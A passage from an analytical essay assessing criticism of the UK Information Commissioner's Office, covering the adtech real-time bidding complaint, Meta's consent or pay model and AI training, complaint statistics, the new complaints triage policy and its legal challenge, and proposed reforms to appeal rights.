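The ICO says it oversaw the ministry's own investigation and received the ministry's assurance that it had taken the necessary steps to reduce the risk of a repeat. It calls the case challenging because of the injunction and the highly classified material, and has since reviewed which of its staff need higher security clearance. Secrecy may explain why an investigation was difficult before July 2025, but not why the ICO took no formal action afterwards. The public sector approach, which delli Santi blames, does not explain it either, because Edwards promised when he launched that policy that the office would go on investigating breaches as before, and he kept fines for the worst cases. The ICO was more lenient here than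 its own policy required, and this case supports delli Santi's criticism better than any other.

This decision led to the open letter of 21 November 2025, in which more than 70 organisations, academics and practitioners asked the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to open an inquiry into the ICO. Big Brother Watch and the Good Law Project signed it. So did Erdos, who is therefore part of the campaign as well as an analyst of the figures. The signatories also criticised the ICO for not recording how it reached its decision on the Afghan leak, which makes the decision hard to check. The committee had already questioned Edwards in public, and he had defended his approach. When delli Santi mentioned the request again in July 2026, he did not report that the committee had opened an inquiry.

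### eVisas and hiring tools

Delli Santi also cites the Home Office's eVisa scheme, which replaces physical immigration documents with an online record. In 2025, 19 civil society groups complained to the ICO about repeated security failures in the scheme. A freedom of information response showed that the ICO had already received 851 complaints against the Home Office. Delli Santi says the ICO has taken no remedial action, though he does not say how many of the 851 complaints concerned eVisas.

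His other example is the audit of automated hiring tools, which led to recommendations but no enforcement. He treats the recommendations as proof of infringements, but an auditor can recommend better practice without finding a breach. Firms may also be less willing to open their systems to auditors if they expect a penalty. That is a good reason to begin with recommendations, provided the regulator later checks whether the firms followed them.

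### The new duties and delli Santi's remedies

Delli Santi objects that the DUA Act's secondary considerations, such as innovation and crime prevention, imply that data protection is a burden to be weighed against other aims. He argues that enforcement serves those aims since, for instance, people will not support police programmes they do not trust with their data. He expects the new considerations to make the regulator more likely to condone breaches.

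The government's answer is that protecting personal data remains the principal objective. The regulator must only "have regard" to the other matters, so it has to consider them but can still decide that a breach deserves a fine. However, the principal objective is to secure an "appropriate" level of protection, with regard to the interests of the organisations that use data as well as those of the public. An organisation can cite that wording to resist a penalty. So far there is little sign that the Act has made the regulator more lenient towards companies. Investigations fell before it became law, and the ICO fined Capita and Reddit afterwards.

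Delli Santi asked MPs to revive two amendments from Lord Clement-Jones. The first would give the regulator an express duty to investigate infringements and ensure the diligent application of data protection law. Erdos argues that the law already requires something similar, citing a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that regulators must ensure the GDPR "is fully enforced with all due diligence". Putting the duty in a British statute would make it harder to overlook. But a duty to investigate every infringement could overwhelm a body that receives more than 76,000 complaints a year, so Parliament would have to specify how far each investigation must go.

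The second amendment would limit how many reprimands an organisation could receive before the regulator had to take stronger action, such as an enforcement notice and a fine. ORG's alternative annual report proposes a stricter limit of one. Either rule would have dealt with the backlogs in Plymouth, Devon and Dorset. But with reprimands down to seven a year, a limit would seldom apply, and it might encourage the regulator to close cases with private advice to avoid using up a reprimand. A strict limit would also force stronger action against large departments for unrelated mistakes. It would work better if it applied only to repeated failings of the same kind and required an enforcement notice, with a fine left to the regulator's discretion.

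## The online advertising complaint and the right to challenge inaction

ORG's longest dispute with the ICO is about online advertising. In 2018 Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, and Michael Veale, an academic at University College London, complained that the industry was breaking data protection law on a huge scale. The ICO largely agreed with them in 2019, and seven years later it told the government that many of the same problems remained. Delli Santi, who was not one of the complainants, cites the complaint as evidence that the ICO can find lawbreaking across a whole industry and fail to stop it. The tribunal case that followed showed that complainants can do little when the regulator closes their case, and he wants Parliament to change that.

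### How real-time bidding works

Many websites sell advertising space by real-time bidding, an auction that takes milliseconds, according to GDPR Report's *Legal action brought against ICO over alleged adtech GDPR breaches* (2020). It works roughly as follows, as Open Rights Group's *Our Adtech challenge* explains:

1. Someone opens a web page with space for an advert, and software on the page collects details of the visit, such as what the person is reading and on what kind of device.
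2. An advertising exchange sends those details to a large number of companies that might want to show this person an advert.
3. Each company can match the details to a profile it already holds, often with help from data brokers, and decides how much to bid.
4. The winner's advert appears on the page. The losing bidders have received the data too, and the system does not reliably stop them from keeping it or passing it on.

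This is hard to reconcile with the UK GDPR. Consent is valid only if people know what they are agreeing to, and visitors can't know that when their data goes to companies they have never heard of. A page about an illness or a religion can reveal sensitive facts about its reader, and advertisers need explicit consent to use those. Organisations must also keep personal data secure and collect no more than they need. ORG says there are thousands of recipients and the ICO said "potentially hundreds", but a website could not properly check even hundreds.

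### From the complaint to the tribunal

Killock and Veale complained in September 2018 about Google's auction system and the one designed by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body. Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave supplied an expert report and made the same complaint in Ireland.

In June 2019 the ICO published a report that confirmed much of the complaint. Simon McDougall, the executive director in charge, said that using sensitive data for adverts required explicit consent, "which is not happening right now" (quoted in ITPro's *What is AdTech*). But the ICO gave the industry six months to work on the problems instead of using its powers.

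The industry concentrated on how websites ask for consent. In August 2019 the ICO told the industry by email that further fixes of this kind were "unlikely to be able to tackle" problems with security and sensitive data, according to Ryan, Killock and Veale's *Response to the ICO's blog on regulating adtech*. Yet by January 2020 the ICO was "encouraged" by the industry's steps and had agreed principles with the IAB, according to ITPro's *ICO faces legal action over ‘failure to regulate’ adtech industry*. Killock objected in Open Rights Group's *Data regulator ICO fails to enforce the law* that the ICO had set "no actual date for compliance". The ICO's optimism is hard to defend because it had already said that better consent notices were unlikely to solve the security problem.

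The ICO paused its work during the pandemic and closed the complaint in September 2020. Computer Weekly's *ICO sued over ‘failure’ to address ad industry practices* reported that the ICO had closed the whole investigation, but by ORG's own account the ICO resumed investigating the industry and ended only the individual complaint. The closure still mattered to Killock and Veale because a complainant has a right to updates and can go to a tribunal. The ICO told them the outcome was that their complaint had "assisted and informed" its wider approach, but it did not decide whether anyone had infringed their rights.

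Killock and Veale went to the tribunal under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a complainant ask for an order making the regulator progress a complaint. In *James Killock and Michael Veale v ICO* (2021), the Upper Tribunal rejected the ICO's argument that a grievance about a whole industry was not a real complaint. It held that the tribunal, not the ICO, decides whether the ICO took appropriate steps in response to a complaint, and it agreed that the law on challenging the regulator needed reform. But it refused to reopen the case because section 166 gave it no power to judge whether the outcome was proper. Killock and Veale would have needed judicial review in the High Court to challenge the outcome.

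ORG decided not to appeal. The ICO had published another critical report on the industry on the day of the judgment, and ORG predicted, far too optimistically, that "the end of tracking seems nigh".

### What the ICO has done about tracking

In May 2026 the ICO (2026) advised the government that some companies had improved but that many of the problems it identified in 2019 "still exist today". These include invalid consent, unlawful use of sensitive data, and supply chains in which it is unclear who will process people's information. Delli Santi quotes this admission in his July article. It helps his case more than ORG's own criticism of the industry could, because it comes from the regulator.

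The ICO has taken some action on cookies. It reviewed the UK's top 200 websites, 52 of which improved their practices, and then extended the review to 1,000 sites, according to Lewis Silkin's *Data decisions and a new direction* (2025). It also took action against Sky Betting and Gaming for using people's data for advertising without consent, which is relevant to the targeting of problem gamblers, one of the harms delli Santi lists. But a better cookie banner only helps people who refuse cookies, because the data of anyone who accepts can still go to the bidders. Erdos (2024), in *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action?*, noted that none of the ICO's 2023-24 penalties under the electronic communications rules concerned online tracking.

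The May advice also proposes relaxing the law. At present a website needs consent to store or read information on a visitor's device for any kind of advertising. The ICO argues that companies have little reason to develop less intrusive adverts, because they need the same consent either way and believe that tracking is more profitable. It suggests an exception for adverts based on the subject of the page, the type of device, the time of day and the visitor's city or region. The website itself would do most of the work of delivering these adverts, and outside companies would see identifiable data only for specific tasks, such as billing.

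Delli Santi describes this as a proposal to "lower legal protections against online tracking and profiling". It would remove a consent requirement, but advertising based on people's behaviour would still need consent. The ICO also rejected an option closer to the current auctions, partly because a company could receive data to detect fraud and then use it to target adverts, which the ICO would struggle to police. Delli Santi has better evidence for connecting the proposal to the ICO's promises on economic growth, because the ICO itself says that the project supports them. Members of the public consulted by the ICO wanted slightly stricter rules than it proposed. They wanted a say once adverts depended on which town they were in, though the difference between a town and a city offers little protection.

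### Meta's "consent or pay" model

For years Meta made targeted advertising part of the standard terms for using Facebook and Instagram in the UK. In August 2023, when Meta planned to ask for consent in the EU but not in the UK, the ICO (2023) said it was "considering an appropriate response". Two years later the ICO (2025) welcomed Meta's decision to let UK users choose between accepting targeted adverts and paying for an ad-free subscription.

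The ICO's reasons were that the old arrangement broke UK law, that the new one gives people a choice, and that platforms need to make money. It also said that Meta had cut its starting price during their talks to about half what EU users pay. Barczentewicz, in *Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler “pay or consent” in the UK?*, gives the prices as £2.99 in the UK and €5.99 in the EU. He adds that EU users have a third option that UK users don't, free use with less personalised adverts. In Open Rights Group's *Meta fails to respect data rights with consent or pay scheme*, the group's James Baker asked for something similar, arguing that Meta must choose adverts in another way for people who refuse consent.

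The ICO's later research on such models gives some reason for doubt. About a fifth of participants did not know what the options meant for their data, and fewer than half of those who consented in a simulation understood that third parties could receive their data. Most participants (76%) agreed that websites have to make money somehow, but people who misunderstand what they are agreeing to have not given informed consent, regardless of the price.

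Delli Santi wrote in July 2026 that the EU had found Meta's "consent or pay" model unlawful "on the basis of equivalent data protection rules". This misstates the legal basis. The European Commission ruled against the model under the Digital Markets Act, as Decision Marketing's *ICO risks row for backing Meta over UK consent or pay* reported. That Act governs the conduct of the largest platforms and is separate from the GDPR.

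EU data protection law does cast doubt on the model. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board said in an opinion that "in most cases" large platforms could not obtain valid consent this way, as quoted by EPIC, an American privacy group. But this was general guidance, not a ruling against Meta. The EU's Court of Justice had also accepted in July 2023 that a company might charge "an appropriate fee" for a version without the tracking, as Stephenson Harwood explains, though it did not say what fee would be appropriate.

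### The complaints about AI training

EU regulators got Meta to suspend its plans to train AI on users' posts, and the pause at first covered the UK too. ORG then complained to the ICO on behalf of ORG staff, asking for urgent measures because Meta was not legally bound to keep to the pause. On 13 September 2024 Meta said it would resume its plans in the UK, and the ICO did not stop it.

The ICO closed the complaints after it had "engaged" with Meta, according to *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* by Open Rights Group (ORG). The ICO would not describe that engagement, citing a legal restriction on disclosing what companies tell it. It said publicly that it was satisfied that Meta had made objecting simpler and given people more time to do it. ORG replied that the link for objecting was a single word in a 166-word notice, and that the ICO had not explained why Meta could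 rely on an opt-out at all.

Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its interests outweigh the risks to the people concerned. In *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, delli Santi (2024) argued that selling an AI product is too one-sided an interest to pass that test. He noted that X signed its undertaking in the EU after the Irish regulator took it to court, and that LinkedIn had begun using data in the UK without trying to do so in the EU.

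He also suggested a motive for the ICO to leave the rules unclear. AI companies could fight enforcement action with expensive appeals, and formally approving the training might contradict European readings of the same law, so the ICO did neither. This is speculation about the ICO's thinking, but the complainants did not get a reasoned answer. He compared the episode to online advertising, where "years of ICO recognition of problems have resulted in no actual change". The comparison is imperfect, because the ICO had found the advertising industry's practices unlawful but made no such finding about Meta's training.

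### What happens to ordinary complaints

Delli Santi told MPs in 2025 that the ICO had taken "regulatory action" in just one of 25,582 complaints lodged in 2024. The figure comes from a freedom of information disclosure, and ORG repeats it in its petition. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2025) records a minister telling the Lords that the ICO received 41,271 complaints that year, so the 25,582 can't be all of them.

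"Regulatory action" is also a narrow category because it excludes informal action, such as advice to the organisation, which the ICO (2025) treats as the nearest equivalent to upholding a complaint. In 2024-25 the ICO issued 36,196 decisions that offered advice or recommendations, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. Complaints that staff pass to investigators are labelled separately. The ICO (2024) notes that enforcement can also start from other sources, such as an organisation reporting its own breach.

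Delli Santi exaggerated when he said that victims have a better chance of winning the lottery than of finding meaningful redress. A letter from the ICO may be all someone needs to get a copy of their records. But advice does little for a person whose address has already reached an abuser, and delli Santi asked MPs to require specialist officers and better support for victims of violence against women.

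Criticism of the ICO's delays is better founded. The share of complainants who had no response within 90 days rose from about 15% in 2023-24 to 70% in 2024-25, and the number of open cases rose from 9,168 to 15,810. The ICO blamed rising demand, but Erdos notes that it received only 6.5% more complaints that year. Demand became a more serious problem in 2025-26, when complaints far exceeded the ICO's highest forecast of 55,000.

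### The new complaints policy

In February 2026 the ICO adopted a policy for sorting complaints before deciding how far to investigate them. Staff consider how much harm the person suffered, how many others are affected, whether any are vulnerable, and whether the case fits the ICO's strategic priorities or the public interest. Harm is low if an employer answers a request for data two days late, but high if a school emails a child's medical details to every parent. The ICO may record a less serious complaint "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation. It may look again if enough complaints about the same organisation build up, and during consultation it gave the example of six in two months.

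The ICO says it has limited resources and should use them where they can do the most good. It promises to assess every complaint individually, and it expects organisations to resolve more cases themselves because the DUA Act obliges them to have a complaints process. An office with this many complaints probably has to do some sorting of this kind.

Delli Santi wrote that the policy would shelve "most complaints", but the ICO has published no estimate of how many. In its consultation response, which names him as its contact, Open Rights Group (ORG, 2025) argued that the policy was unlawful. It said an individual's right to a remedy should not depend on the regulator's priorities. It also warned that complaints would rise because organisations would pick up bad habits while they waited for complaints to reach the threshold. Asked what the policy would cost it, ORG answered "Additional litigation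 costs (judicial reviews)".

Killock's lawyers threatened a judicial review in Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026). The ICO replied that its initial screening counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources, according to Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026). In June the Good Law Project, which is supporting the challenge, said it would sue if the ICO kept using the policy to ignore valid complaints.

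The leading case, *Delo* (2023), favours the ICO. The Court of Appeal held that the ICO must consider each complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. It can stop once it has reached a view on how likely it is that the organisation broke the law. ORG reads this as permission to close only those complaints that lack evidence. That reading seems too hopeful, because the High Court had said in the same case that the ICO could decide to take no further action even on a complaint that was not spurious, according to a later tribunal ruling published by Open Court Data.

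Mishcon de Reya make a narrower and better argument. If the ICO files away a complaint because the harm was slight, it may never form the view *Delo* requires on whether anyone broke the law. The outcome could depend on what the screening staff record. They also cite a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a regulator which finds a breach may decline to correct it only in exceptional cases. British courts usually follow such rulings on the GDPR but do not have to, and *Delo* would still bind a High Court judge.

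### Appeals and complaints by public interest groups

Companies can challenge the ICO much more easily than complainants can. Experian and the facial recognition company Clearview AI both challenged ICO notices before the tribunal, which could decide whether the ICO had been right. A complainant can use the same tribunal only to get a stalled complaint moving. Delli Santi writes that people who want to contest a decision "on merit" must pay for judicial review, but this understates the gap, because the court in a judicial review normally considers whether a decision was lawful and rational, not whether it was correct.

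Delli Santi wants the tribunal to be able to review the substance of the ICO's response to a complaint, and asked MPs to revive Lord Clement-Jones's amendments that would allow this. By his account, the government had objected in the Lords that the tribunal was not "competent" enough. He replied that it already judges the merits when companies appeal, which is a good answer. A more serious difficulty is that if even a small share of complainants appealed, the ICO could spend much of its time defending decisions about minor cases. Erdos suggests avoiding this by allowing a full review only for complaints with a public interest rationale.

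Delli Santi also wants to let groups such as ORG complain on the public's behalf without a named victim. UK law already allows a group to act for a person who authorises it, as ORG did for its staff in a complaint about Meta. But people can hardly authorise a complaint about tracking they don't know is happening. In the advertising case, the ICO had also tried to argue that Killock and Veale were not really complainants. The change would let campaigners take up more of the regulator's time with causes they choose. It could also save time if one well-documented complaint about an industry replaced hundreds of poorly documented ones from individuals.
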